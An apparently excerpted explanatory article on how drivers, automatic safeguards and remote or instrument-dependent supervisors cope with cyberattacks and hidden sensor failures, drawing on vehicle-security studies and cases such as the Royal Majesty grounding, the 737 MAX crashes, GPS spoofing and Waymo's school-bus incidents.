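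When the car weaved, a recorded voice said, "Your safety is compromised. Slow down and prepare to pull over." Drivers who heard it slowed by about 15 mph on average, compared with 9 mph for drivers who did not. For the siren and the dashboard lights, the message said only that the driver's comfort and convenience might be affected and that they might be distracted, and it had no measurable effect on speed. The clear instruction seems to have worked better than the vague message, but it also accompanied the most alarming attack, which always came last.

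The warnings also came late. Each attack lasted two to four seconds, so it was over before the message began. A late warning may be acceptable when a driver needs to pull over and stop using a compromised car, but it doesn't help the driver keep the car in its lane.

Half of the drivers had also taken a 10-to-15-minute course on cyberattacks. They slowed down more for the dashboard lights than untrained drivers and spent more time braking hard after all three attacks, but they checked their mirrors and changed their grip on the wheel less often after the siren and the weaving. The researchers count slowing down and braking hard as good responses, which makes sense when a car is changing lanes by itself, but braking hard for a false siren without checking the mirror could be what an attacker wants. In *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, drivers who had taken a course based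 on the same teaching method looked at information relevant to the attack more often than drivers given placebo training, so training does not have to narrow people's attention.

Telling drivers that an attack is possible, and what to do if one happens, can make them respond much faster. In *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, 50 people each drove a medium-heavy truck on real roads, and the researchers attacked its instrument display during the drive. Drivers who knew nothing about the threat took an average of 30.3 seconds to react. Those who knew an attack was possible took 16.1 seconds, and those who also had simple instructions took 7.5 seconds. All the drivers with instructions stopped. The ordinary drivers among them took 224 metres to stop, compared with 828 metres for those told nothing.

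These drivers had the information before they set off, according to *Factors influencing driver response toward an instrument cluster cyberattack*, a thesis that appears to describe the same experiment. The results therefore support teaching drivers a procedure, but do not show that a warning during an attack would work as well. Drivers who have just heard that their truck might be attacked are also far more alert to an attack than drivers who took a course a year ago.

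A message that mentions hacking can confuse people who aren't expecting it. In *How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers’ Trust and Attitudes* (Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues, 2022), 37 drivers saw a ransom demand on the centre screen while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway. The attack did not affect how the car drove, but some drivers could not tell whether the hackers had taken over the screen or the car, and some felt they had to take control. Others ignored the message, and one considered it the carmaker's problem. Some turned their attention to the screen before checking the road, although several said they became more alert afterwards.

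The message was a criminal's demand, and a warning from the car could be much clearer. It could state whether the steering and brakes still work, which several drivers wanted to know, and whether to keep driving, pull over or leave the automation off. None of these experiments tested a live warning from the car that named a cyberattack, so it is uncertain whether the word "cyberattack" would help. I would leave it out of anything the driver has to act on within seconds, because the instruction matters more than the cause and the word could prompt an unnecessary takeover.

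An attacker who controls the screen could also suppress a real warning or display a false takeover request. Payre and colleagues suggest using a sound and light system, independent of the hacked display, to confirm the state of the car and its automation. This would protect against a compromised screen, but if the system relied on the same misleading camera data as the automation, it would wrongly indicate that the car was operating normally.

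## What can act when the driver sees no reason to?

A driver who sees a clean 60 sign has no reason to brake, and a car that has read it as 100 has no basis for a warning. Anything that prevents the crash has to work without either of them detecting the error.

An automatic system can act if its trigger doesn't depend on a person seeing the cause. The trigger could be a shrinking gap to the car ahead or a disagreement between two position estimates. The measurement should come from a sensor that the fault or attack hasn't also affected, and it should come early enough for the car to slow down or steer away. Since most alarms for rare failures are false, the automatic response should do little harm when nothing is wrong. Designers also have to decide in advance whether the driver or the system has final control when they disagree, because there is no time to decide on the road.

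The roadworks sign is a hard case, because no other sensor can read the number on it. But the car may well detect the traffic cones, so it could be limited to 80 km/h near cones, whatever it reads on the signs. If a worker steps out 40 metres ahead and the car immediately brakes hard (7 metres per second squared), it stops from 80 km/h in 35 metres. From 100 km/h, it would still be doing 52 km/h when it reached the worker. If the limit really is 100, driving at 80 adds nine seconds per kilometre.

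### Braking, limits and stopping

Automatic emergency braking calculates the time to collision with whatever is ahead and brakes when that time falls below a threshold. The calculation doesn't depend on what caused the danger, so the system can respond whether the cause is a spoofed sensor, a software bug or a distracted driver. It can't respond to an object it doesn't detect, and braking alone doesn't correct bad steering.

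Limits on steering and acceleration apply to every command, whether or not the car detects a problem. OpenPilot's safety checks, for example, block commands to accelerate by more than 2 metres per second squared or brake by more than 3.5. Steering limits delay the car's departure from its lane. From the middle of a 3.6-metre lane, a car accelerating sideways at 3 metres per second squared reaches the line in about 0.8 seconds, but at 1 metre per second squared it takes 1.3. The limits still have to allow about 2 metres per second squared, because a car needs that much to follow a bend with a 300-metre radius at 90 km/h, so an attacker can do a lot of damage with steering that would be normal on a bend.

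The most drastic option is a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car slows and usually stops because no one has taken over. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre should not be called minimal risk if the vehicle performs it without analysing its surroundings, and that stopping does not necessarily make the risk acceptable. *Automated vehicles* (2026) considers the hard shoulder usually the least risky place to stop on a motorway, and says there should be a strong incentive to move a car that has stopped in a traffic lane onto the hard shoulder or back into the traffic.

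### Which measures prevented accidents?

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these measures in simulation. The simulated car ran a recent version of OpenPilot, the system that Sato and colleagues attacked with their dirty road patch. The car travelled at 50 mph (80 km/h) and caught up with slower traffic in six scenarios, such as another car cutting in or the car ahead braking to a stop.

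The researchers altered the software's outputs by amounts that earlier studies had reported for patches, rather than simulating the patches themselves. In one attack, the car overestimated the distance to the car ahead, by 10 metres at first and by 38 metres once the real gap was below 20 metres. In another, it received a false value for the curve it should follow, which could change the steering by up to 10 degrees. A combined attack did both. The researchers ran each attack 120 times, and without safety measures every run ended in an accident.

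| Safety measures | False distance: accidents prevented | False curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Emergency braking alone, using the false data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking alone, with independent data | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver, limits and independent emergency braking | 100% | 53% | 52% |

Emergency braking that used its own data prevented every accident caused by the false distances. That result probably makes the system look better than it is. At 50 mph, the simulated system was set to brake at 90% of full force once the time to collision fell below 5.9 seconds, which is about 53 metres behind a car doing 30 mph. Drivers often get closer than that before changing lanes, so a real car with this setting would brake fairly often when it didn't need to. Chen and colleagues do not report how often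 the simulated system braked unnecessarily.

No combination prevented much more than half of the accidents caused by the false curve. Emergency braking helped only because there was traffic. The car accelerated towards the vehicle ahead. This triggered the brakes, which stopped the car before it left its lane.

Small differences in the table mean little, since chance alone could move a result near 50% by about nine percentage points. OpenPilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any attack, mostly when the car ahead suddenly stopped on a bend, so the attacks did not cause every accident. The results for the driver alone against false distances add up to only 92%, so the true figure could be as high as 48%.

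### A driver who always notices something

The simulated driver never reacts to the patch, which is realistic for a hidden attack. Instead, the driver brakes after a collision warning, an unexpected acceleration or another visible consequence, such as a gap of less than a car's length. The driver steers back to the centre after a lane departure warning or when the car comes within half a metre of a lane line. Each reaction begins exactly 2.5 seconds after its trigger.

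Chen and colleagues repeated the tests with other reaction times. A driver who reacted in one second prevented 78% of the accidents caused by the false curve, compared with 48% at 2.5 seconds and 40% at 3.5. Quicker reactions helped less against false distances, where the one-second driver prevented only 53%. The driver may have too little road left to stop by the time the gap looks dangerous.

These simulated drivers also always react, whereas on the test track 28% of drivers looked at the obstacle and hit it anyway. If 28% of Chen and colleagues' drivers did nothing, the best result would fall from 69% to about 50%. But some real drivers would react faster than 2.5 seconds. In four of the six scenarios, OpenPilot came within half a metre of a lane line even without an attack, so the simulated driver may sometimes have begun correcting the steering before the attack had any effect.

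*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) used a similar driver. Its simulated attacker stopped as soon as the driver took control, but a sticker or a false satellite signal would still be there.

*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) describes simulated attacks in which malicious software added a faint patch to the camera image of the car ahead, making the cruise control overestimate the distance. The outcome depended heavily on what the simulated driver could notice, which included the patch itself on the car's display. With emergency braking off, 20% of attacks caused a crash if the driver could notice an average image change of 1%, but 83% did if the driver's threshold was above 1.5%. The higher figure is more plausible, because the patches were almost imperceptible in a separate test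 with 30 people.

### Who prevails?

Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding command limits and independent emergency braking reduced that to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the order of priority, because emergency braking overrode the driver even though avoiding many of these accidents required steering.

That can't be the whole explanation. Adding only the command limits, which had the lowest priority, reduced the figure to 38%, and adding emergency braking then raised it again. The limits might have interfered with the driver's own commands, but the published results don't confirm this or give another reason. Until someone explains the drop, it is weak evidence about emergency braking, though it is better evidence that safety features need testing together.

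A sensible rule would let emergency braking take over the brakes but leave the steering to the driver. If the driver brakes harder than the system does, the car should apply the driver's braking. The harder case is a driver who presses the accelerator to cancel braking that seems pointless. In clear daylight, the driver can probably see that the road is empty. In fog, the radar may have detected something the driver can't see. The car could let the driver cancel the emergency stop but keep its speed low for a few seconds, which would limit the harm if either the driver or the radar was wrong.

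### Adjusting the controls by degrees

Wasif and colleagues avoid an abrupt switch between normal driving and an emergency response. When their risk score passes a threshold, software chooses a safeguard, such as restricting the steering, adding some braking or capping the speed, and blends it with the command the car was about to carry out:

final command = (1 − *α*) × normal command + *α* × safeguarded command

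Here *α* runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the risk. If the car was about to accelerate at 1 m/s² and the safeguard calls for braking at 3 m/s², an *α* of 0.5 makes the car brake at 1 m/s². The software also smooths the risk score and limits how fast *α* can change, so a brief false alarm causes only a slight tug, but the response to a real emergency is slower too.

A failure that shows up in only one of the three checks may not trigger any of this. With the settings used in the tests, if the other two checks read zero, even the worst possible wrong curve could raise the score only to the threshold, not past it.

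People took over in 37% of the runs with altered steering or acceleration commands and 3% of those with a false obstacle. With the best comparison method, people took over in 74% and 17%, respectively. These results are encouraging, but the paper does not describe who took over or what they noticed, so it can't show how the system would perform with a driver who has no cue that something is wrong. The cars also averaged only about 23 km/h.

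The way the software learns is a bigger concern for hidden failures, because it counts a safeguard as successful if no takeover follows within a set time. The wrong safeguard therefore also counts as a success if the supervisor doesn't notice the error. Other parts of the training penalise crashes and near misses, but an unnoticed error that causes neither would reinforce the wrong choice.

### When the car brakes for nothing

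False braking can cause a crash, usually because the car behind hits the one that braked. In 2022, NHTSA began investigating Honda cars after 278 complaints about emergency braking with no apparent obstacle, six of which alleged a collision. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) cites testimony at a California hearing that driverless cars stop suddenly and cause accidents. Neither source gives a rate per kilometre.

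Emergency braking prevents many crashes. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2017 that US cars with collision warning and emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as the same models without them. Her figures come from ordinary driving, not attacks, but they make it hard to argue that the system should be removed because it sometimes brakes for nothing.

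It is more useful to make the response milder when the evidence is weak. If the driver behind brakes equally hard but starts later, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. With a 1.5-second delay, a full stop from 100 km/h shrinks the gap by 42 metres, so a car following 30 metres behind would crash. Slowing by 20 km/h shrinks it by only about 8 metres.

Wasif and colleagues measured the effects of intervening too much. Without a penalty for using the safeguards, the car's average speed fell by 27%, and it completed 74% of its trips successfully instead of 85%. Safety violations barely changed, at 0.72 per trip compared with 0.75.

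An intervention can also replace one accident with another. Chen and colleagues tested a neural network that took over the controls during an attack, using accurate sensor data they gave it. When the attack falsified distances, the network prevented nearly all collisions with the car ahead, but in 66% of runs the car left its lane or hit a vehicle alongside.

### Backups that fail together

A backup that uses the same false sensor data may be little better than no backup. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the success rate of emergency braking fell from 100% to 19% when it shared the false data. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks* found a smaller gap. The safety measures together prevented 51% of crashes when emergency braking had its own camera, but only 17% when it shared the cruise control's camera or was off.

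The separate camera triggered the brakes in every run, but it did so too late in nearly half of them. The attack had changed the car's speed so gradually that braking began with too little distance left. The researchers also tested the attack on a real Lexus running OpenPilot, which hit a dummy car at the end of a 50-metre approach. The warning came between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds before the collision. A backup therefore needs enough time to act as well as its own sensor.

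Combining the sensors' data doesn't solve this if the false source can dominate the result. In the same study, adding radar to the camera did not prevent the collisions. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found in *Drift with Devil* that most false satellite signals moved a combined position estimate by less than half a metre. But when the estimate was already uncertain, the false signal could dominate it to the point that the software rejected the accurate sensors as outliers. This is a good reason to keep at least one check that doesn't depend on the combined estimate.

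### When stopping is the harm

An attacker may only want the car to stop. Around ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, and others have blocked buses, trams and emergency vehicles, according to Tandon and colleagues. In Austin, several pulled over in severe weather, as intended, but partly blocked a ramp. None of these incidents was reported as an attack, but an attacker who triggered the same response could cause similar disruption. The examples come mainly from news reports, officials and public hearings, so they can't show how often stopping causes harm.

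A car that misinterprets its surroundings may also choose the wrong manoeuvre. Tandon and colleagues list a crash in which a driverless car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had already hit. An investigation commissioned by Cruise, which operated the car, found that the car had stopped, misclassified the impact as a side collision, and then tried to pull over with her underneath.

If the car can work out which source is false, it may not have to stop. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, compare the car's estimated position with lane markings and a detailed map, then use the other sources to correct the estimate. They tested this in a simulator and on recorded data. An attacker has less to gain if the car can keep driving, but if the correction is wrong, the car continues at speed in the wrong place.

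### A position that slips by one metre

Suppose a false satellite signal shifts a car's estimated position to the right by 9 centimetres per second until the error reaches one metre, and the car drifts left to compensate. If the car starts with 90 centimetres to spare on each side, its wheels reach the left lane line after ten seconds and end up 10 centimetres over it.

*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence designed for almost this case. A camera measures where the car is between the lane lines, and software compares this with the car's position on the map. The two normally differ by less than 0.6 metres, so the software adds up only the part of each difference above 0.6 and responds when the total exceeds 0.1. In the example, with 20 readings per second, it responds after about seven seconds, when the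 car is 0.63 metres off-centre.

The table assumes that a watching driver notices the drift at 45 centimetres and takes one second to respond. The alarm rows use the average takeover times from earlier studies.

| Response | Correction begins | Furthest from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Driver alone, watching the lane | 6 s | 0.54 m, inside the line |
| Driver alone, looking away | Never | 1.00 m, over by 10 cm |
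| Driver with an alarm, average response | 9.7 s | 0.88 m, just inside |
| Driver with an alarm, had been reading | 10.6 s | 0.96 m, over by 6 cm |
| Car slows but still steers by the false position | Never | 1.00 m, over by 10 cm |
| Car slows and steers by the lane markings | 7 s | 0.63 m, inside the line |

An attentive driver does best here because the lane lines are clearly visible and the drift is slow. The alarm mainly helps a driver who has looked away, and even then it barely works. If the position kept drifting at 0.3 metres per second, the average driver with an alarm would be 58 centimetres over the line before correcting, whereas the car could start correcting 66 centimetres from the centre, while still inside its lane.

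Slowing down is not enough if the car still steers by the false position. Shen, Luo and colleagues tested this on recordings from real roads, with braking at 4 metres per second squared. On one highway recording, the attack still succeeded in over 75% of cases, even though the software detected it every time. When the car also changed how it estimated its position, it always stopped inside its lane.

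Their car can't rely on the lane markings alone, because an attacker could have altered those instead of the position data. It gives less weight to whichever source shows the car further from the lane centre over time. This rule works against the fast attacks they tested, but it might not work against our slow one. The car follows the false position so closely that the false source shows it near the centre, while the accurate camera shows it well to one side. Under the published formula, the car would therefore give more weight to the false source. The rule needs to be tested against slow attacks before anyone relies on it.

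The defence also needs visible lane markings, although only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts succeeded on stretches without them. It produced no false alarms in the tests, but the researchers had tuned it on the same highway and local-road recordings. A separate night-time drive covered only about 25 kilometres, far too little to show that false alarms are as rare as one in 100,000 kilometres. Their system responds to every alarm by stopping the car in its lane. A milder first response would be to slow by 20 km/h and steer by the markings while checking whether the disagreement continues, though this would give an attacker more time to adapt.

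## How do supervisors fare who see only instruments?

A driver whose car follows a false satellite position can still see the lane line getting closer. By contrast, a ship's officer out of sight of land, a pilot in cloud or an operator in a control room depends mostly on instruments, and some of those instruments take their data from the system the person is supposed to check. Accident investigators have studied several such cases closely. In most, independent evidence of the failure was available, but people did not always use it, and sometimes the designers had made it hard to use.

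### Seventeen miles off course

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from the last known one, using the ship's heading and speed. The autopilot kept steering by this estimate, which did not account for the wind and sea pushing the ship westwards. The following night, the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

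According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, although the times it gives for the cable failure and the grounding are about 33 and a half hours apart. The ship drifted off its track at an average of 0.26 metres per second. A car drifting at that speed from the middle of its lane would reach the line in three and a half seconds.

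The receiver signalled the failure with a one-second chirp and the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked. The installer had not connected an external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, and its maker, Raytheon, assumed that other equipment would read the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a failed receiver to send blank or frozen positions, so it had not programmed the autopilot to check for the mark.

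The officers relied on a different alarm, which sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the cable had failed, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed almost perfectly while the ship drifted. The captain also had his officers plot the position on a paper chart every hour, but this added no protection because they copied the position from the GPS receiver.

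The ship had a second receiver, for the land-based Loran-C radio system, which showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 5 pm and 6 pm and found them about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, the ship was by then some 14 miles off course. The NTSB found no evidence of a Loran-C malfunction and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. A depth alarm might also have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it on its harbour setting of zero.

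The officers could also look out of the window. In the evening, the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare kept him from seeing the target, which was probably a different buoy marking a wreck. The second officer, who took over the watch, never found the next buoy but told the master he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. He then acknowledged lookouts' reports of a yellow light, several red lights and, finally, blue and white water dead ahead, but did not act on any of them.

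The investigators described the officers as "sailing the map display". The GPS had been reliable for three and a half years, and the map looked detailed and accurate. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, along with their training and the design of the bridge. Afterwards, STN Atlas updated its software and stopped pairing its system with receivers that could switch to dead reckoning. The NTSB recommended that bridge systems compare several independent position sources, and that critical alarms keep sounding until someone silences them.

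### One false sensor and many alarms

The pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019 quickly noticed that something was wrong but struggled to work out what it was.

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose when this angle was too high, and a high reading from a single sensor could trigger it. On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the difference reached 59 degrees. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on both flights, and all 346 people on board the two planes died.

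MCAS moved the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, for up to about ten seconds at a time. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. On the Lion Air flight, this happened more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time until the last few.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had assessed the danger of unwanted stabiliser movement. In line with guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and correct it immediately. It tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the false reading also set off the captain's stall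 warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test pilots therefore had a much easier problem to diagnose. Boeing rated the hazard "major", the second-lowest of four grades.

The second sensor could have exposed the error, but MCAS did not compare the two. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Indonesian investigators found that an alert meant to show when the sensors disagreed was not working. They also criticised Boeing for not telling pilots about MCAS. Boeing said the alert was not essential to flying the aircraft.

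A different crew had flown the same Lion Air aircraft, with the same fault, on its previous flight. They noticed that it kept trimming itself nose-down, switched off the electric trim and continued to Jakarta, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. The procedure for a runaway stabiliser works whatever the cause, so they did not need to know about the false sensor or MCAS. After landing, the captain reported only the disagreeing instruments and a warning light, not the shaking column or the runaway stabiliser.

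After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued more detailed instructions on the switches. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but by then the aircraft was so far out of trim that the pilots had to keep pulling back to stay level. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS trimmed the nose down once more.

Investigators still disagreed about the pilots' role. Flightradar24, a flight-tracking company, reports that Ethiopia's investigators named MCAS as the sole probable cause. In an unusual step, the NTSB (2022) published its own comments, saying that drafts of the Ethiopian report had not sufficiently addressed human factors.

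Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors. An FAA official quoted by the aviation blog Air101 (2019) said the system would not operate if the sensor readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and would normally operate only once. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019), Boeing said the changes would prevent the conditions in the Lion Air accident "from ever happening again". The changes also spared pilots from diagnosing this fault during a climb. The NTSB asked for a broader requirement that manufacturers relying on a prompt pilot response consider every alert that could accompany the failure.

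### False positions in the air and at sea

Since about 2023, many airline crews have faced false satellite positions. AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024) reports an average of 1,500 affected flights a day, up from 300 in the first half of 2024. The Wall Street Journal (2024) described a similar rise, from a few dozen flights a day in February to more than 1,100 in August. Pilots reported clocks jumping back, false warnings and misdirected flight paths.

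The false terrain warnings are the most troubling. The warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground, so a false position near mountains can produce a "pull up" command during level cruise. In statistics for 2024 and 2025, Thai Airways recorded spoofing on 499 of 2,793 flights and 795 effects on aircraft systems, including 255 "terrain pull up" warnings.

At a cruising height of 11 kilometres, the crew can be sure that such a warning is false, because no mountain is that high and the main altimeter measures air pressure, not satellite signals. They cannot be sure during the approach to an airport in a valley. AIN reports that a spoofed receiver may keep using false data after the aircraft has left the area, so the terrain warnings may still be wrong when the crew needs them. A pilot who has ignored repeated false "pull up" commands might also hesitate at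 a real one. The industry workgroup that studied the problem called the number of false alerts "astounding" and feared that it could undo decades of work on preventing crashes into terrain.

The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) tells crews to limit how far the false position spreads by setting the aircraft clock to its internal source, stopping the inertial navigation system from blending in GPS data where the aircraft allows it, and putting away the head-up display. If their airline has approved the procedure, they can also switch off the forward-looking terrain warning at cruising altitude. Jamming often comes before spoofing, so a sudden loss of GPS may give crews time to prepare. Thai Airways also tells crews to check the logbook for a note that the aircraft has flown through a jamming or spoofing area, and a similar note about the stabiliser could have helped the second Lion Air crew.

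Officials told The Wall Street Journal that spoofing had disrupted some flights but had not posed major safety risks. Crews were more worried, with about 70% of respondents to a survey by OPSGROUP (2024), an association of flight crews and operators, rating their concern as very high or extreme. Both views are plausible, since crews have usually had other ways to navigate and the survey measured worry rather than danger. In *GPS spoofing*, Hytten, an official of Norway's aviation authority, passes on the workgroup's advice to keep several sources of navigation data. But AIN reports that crews were receiving conflicting guidance and incomplete procedures.

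Ships have fewer ways to check a GPS position on open water than near land, where radar and visible landmarks can reveal an error, as they could have done for the Royal Majesty. In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas used false GPS signals to steer a 65-metre yacht off course in the Mediterranean, with its owner's permission. The yacht's electronic chart still showed it on its planned course. When the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025, maritime data companies suspected interference with its satellite navigation, based on the ship's tracking data, which is weaker evidence than an official investigation.

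### Normal readings from a plant under attack

Stuxnet was malicious software that sabotaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Iran has not published an investigation, so most public knowledge of the attack comes from specialists who analysed the code. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by one of those specialists, Ralph Langner, describes how an early version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. Both the operators and the plant's alarm software received the false readings.

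A later version raised the speed of the centrifuges from about 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. In another attack, it took 50 minutes to slow them almost to a stop and speed them up again. Langner pointed out that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection. Breakages were another clue, but an ambiguous one, because these centrifuges often failed anyway.

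The later version began to spread in 2009, and an antivirus company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010. Watching the screens more closely would not have helped the operators, who needed a gauge that bypassed the compromised controllers or a colleague listening to the machines in the hall.

### Asking a person in another state

A person elsewhere can help a driverless taxi when its software is uncertain how to proceed. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses SAE's definition of remote assistance, under which a person gives the car information or advice but the car still does the driving.

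In 2024, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, said its remote agents see live pictures from the car's outside cameras, which they can rewind, and a three-dimensional model of what the car's sensors have detected. An agent can answer a question or suggest a path, but Waymo said the car stays in control and does not rely solely on the agent's input. The camera pictures give the agent some independent evidence, but the model gives much less, since an object the car has missed may be missing from the model too.

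On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The NTSB's preliminary report, the source of this account, does not explain why the agent gave the wrong answer or describe what the agent could see.

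Here, the car had done the right thing until its supervisor made a mistake. Human drivers at the scene evidently did no better, since five other vehicles also passed the bus. Four of them passed before the agent answered, and an agent who saw them might have taken it as a sign that the bus was not loading.

Poor picture quality can make such a question harder to answer. A school bus stop arm is about 45 centimetres across, so a camera that spreads 1,280 pixels over a 90-degree view shows it about 12 pixels wide from 30 metres away. A person with normal eyesight at the same spot would see roughly four times as much detail. A still picture may also catch flashing lights between flashes. A few seconds of video would usually settle the matter.

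Transmission delay matters most if the remote person drives the car directly. If pictures take a quarter of a second to arrive and commands take as long to return, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time, not counting the person's reaction time. A stopped car waiting for advice loses nothing in half a second, but the scene can change between the question and the answer, so the car should check that the answer still applies before it moves.

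Waiting for an available agent can cause much longer delays. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo said its cars were designed to treat such junctions as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but they sometimes asked for confirmation. So many asked at once that requests backed up, and the delays added to the congestion. If agents can answer 60 requests a minute and 100 arrive, the queue grows by 40 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits nearly seven minutes.

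The school bus problem in Austin went beyond one agent's answer. Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. According to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, the company described safety as paramount and stood by its vehicles and technology. The magazine also reports that a Senate investigation later raised concerns about remote assistance. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, an independent safety specialist, says that the recall did not fully fix the problem. The NTSB is investigating another incident on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

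Remote staff can be more useful when they don't have to act within seconds. A Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, braked by itself before it hit a child, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

### What carries over to driving?

The supervisors in these cases had very different amounts of time.

| Case | Independent evidence | Did anyone use it? | Time available |
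|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | Loran-C, water depth, buoys, lookouts | No | Hours, or perhaps 40 minutes from the first shallow water |
| Lion Air, previous flight | The second pilot's instruments, the aircraft's movement | Yes | Minutes |
| 737 MAX accident flights | The same | Partly | Minutes, with many alarms |
| Spoofed airliners | Air pressure, inertial sensors, ground beacons | Usually, it seems | Often many minutes at cruising height |
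| Stuxnet | The sound of the centrifuges, breakages | Not in time | 15 to 50 minutes for each change of speed |
| Austin school bus | Camera pictures of the bus | The agent answered wrongly | As long as the car stayed stopped |

Cross-checking by hand works best when errors grow slowly. A ship's officer can compare two receivers every hour, but a driver who checked the car's position every minute would still miss nearly every dangerous drift. In a car, software has to compare the sources, and like the Royal Majesty's position alarm, it will miss the error if both sources use the same false data.

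A blocked front camera could disable a car's lane centring, sign reading and emergency braking at once, and produce a separate message for each. A carmaker that tests drivers with only one of those messages would repeat Boeing's mistake of testing pilots without all the alerts a real failure would produce. Drivers are also likely to cope less well than airline pilots, who train for emergencies, have written procedures and usually have a colleague beside them.

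Braking and steering are drivers' equivalent of the stabiliser switches. Drivers can do either without knowing what has gone wrong, and they practise both every day. But the previous Lion Air crew had several minutes to see a pattern, while the driver in the roadworks example has a second or two after passing the sign. Early warnings of fog or roadworks could give drivers some of the preparation that pilots have before they enter a spoofing area.

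Drivers can see the road through the windscreen, which is better evidence than most of these supervisors had, but it helps only if they trust it over the display. The Royal Majesty's second officer had windows and two lookouts, and he still believed the map. Drivers could trust a car's display of its surroundings just as much, especially if it has been right for years.

Remote assistance can borrow more from ships and aircraft, because a stopped car can often wait. If a car has stopped for what may be a loading school bus, it could wait until a second agent confirms that the signals are off, or until the bus leaves. This would usually hold up traffic for a minute or two at most. Waiting would be dangerous on a railway crossing, so the car also needs to recognise when it should not wait.
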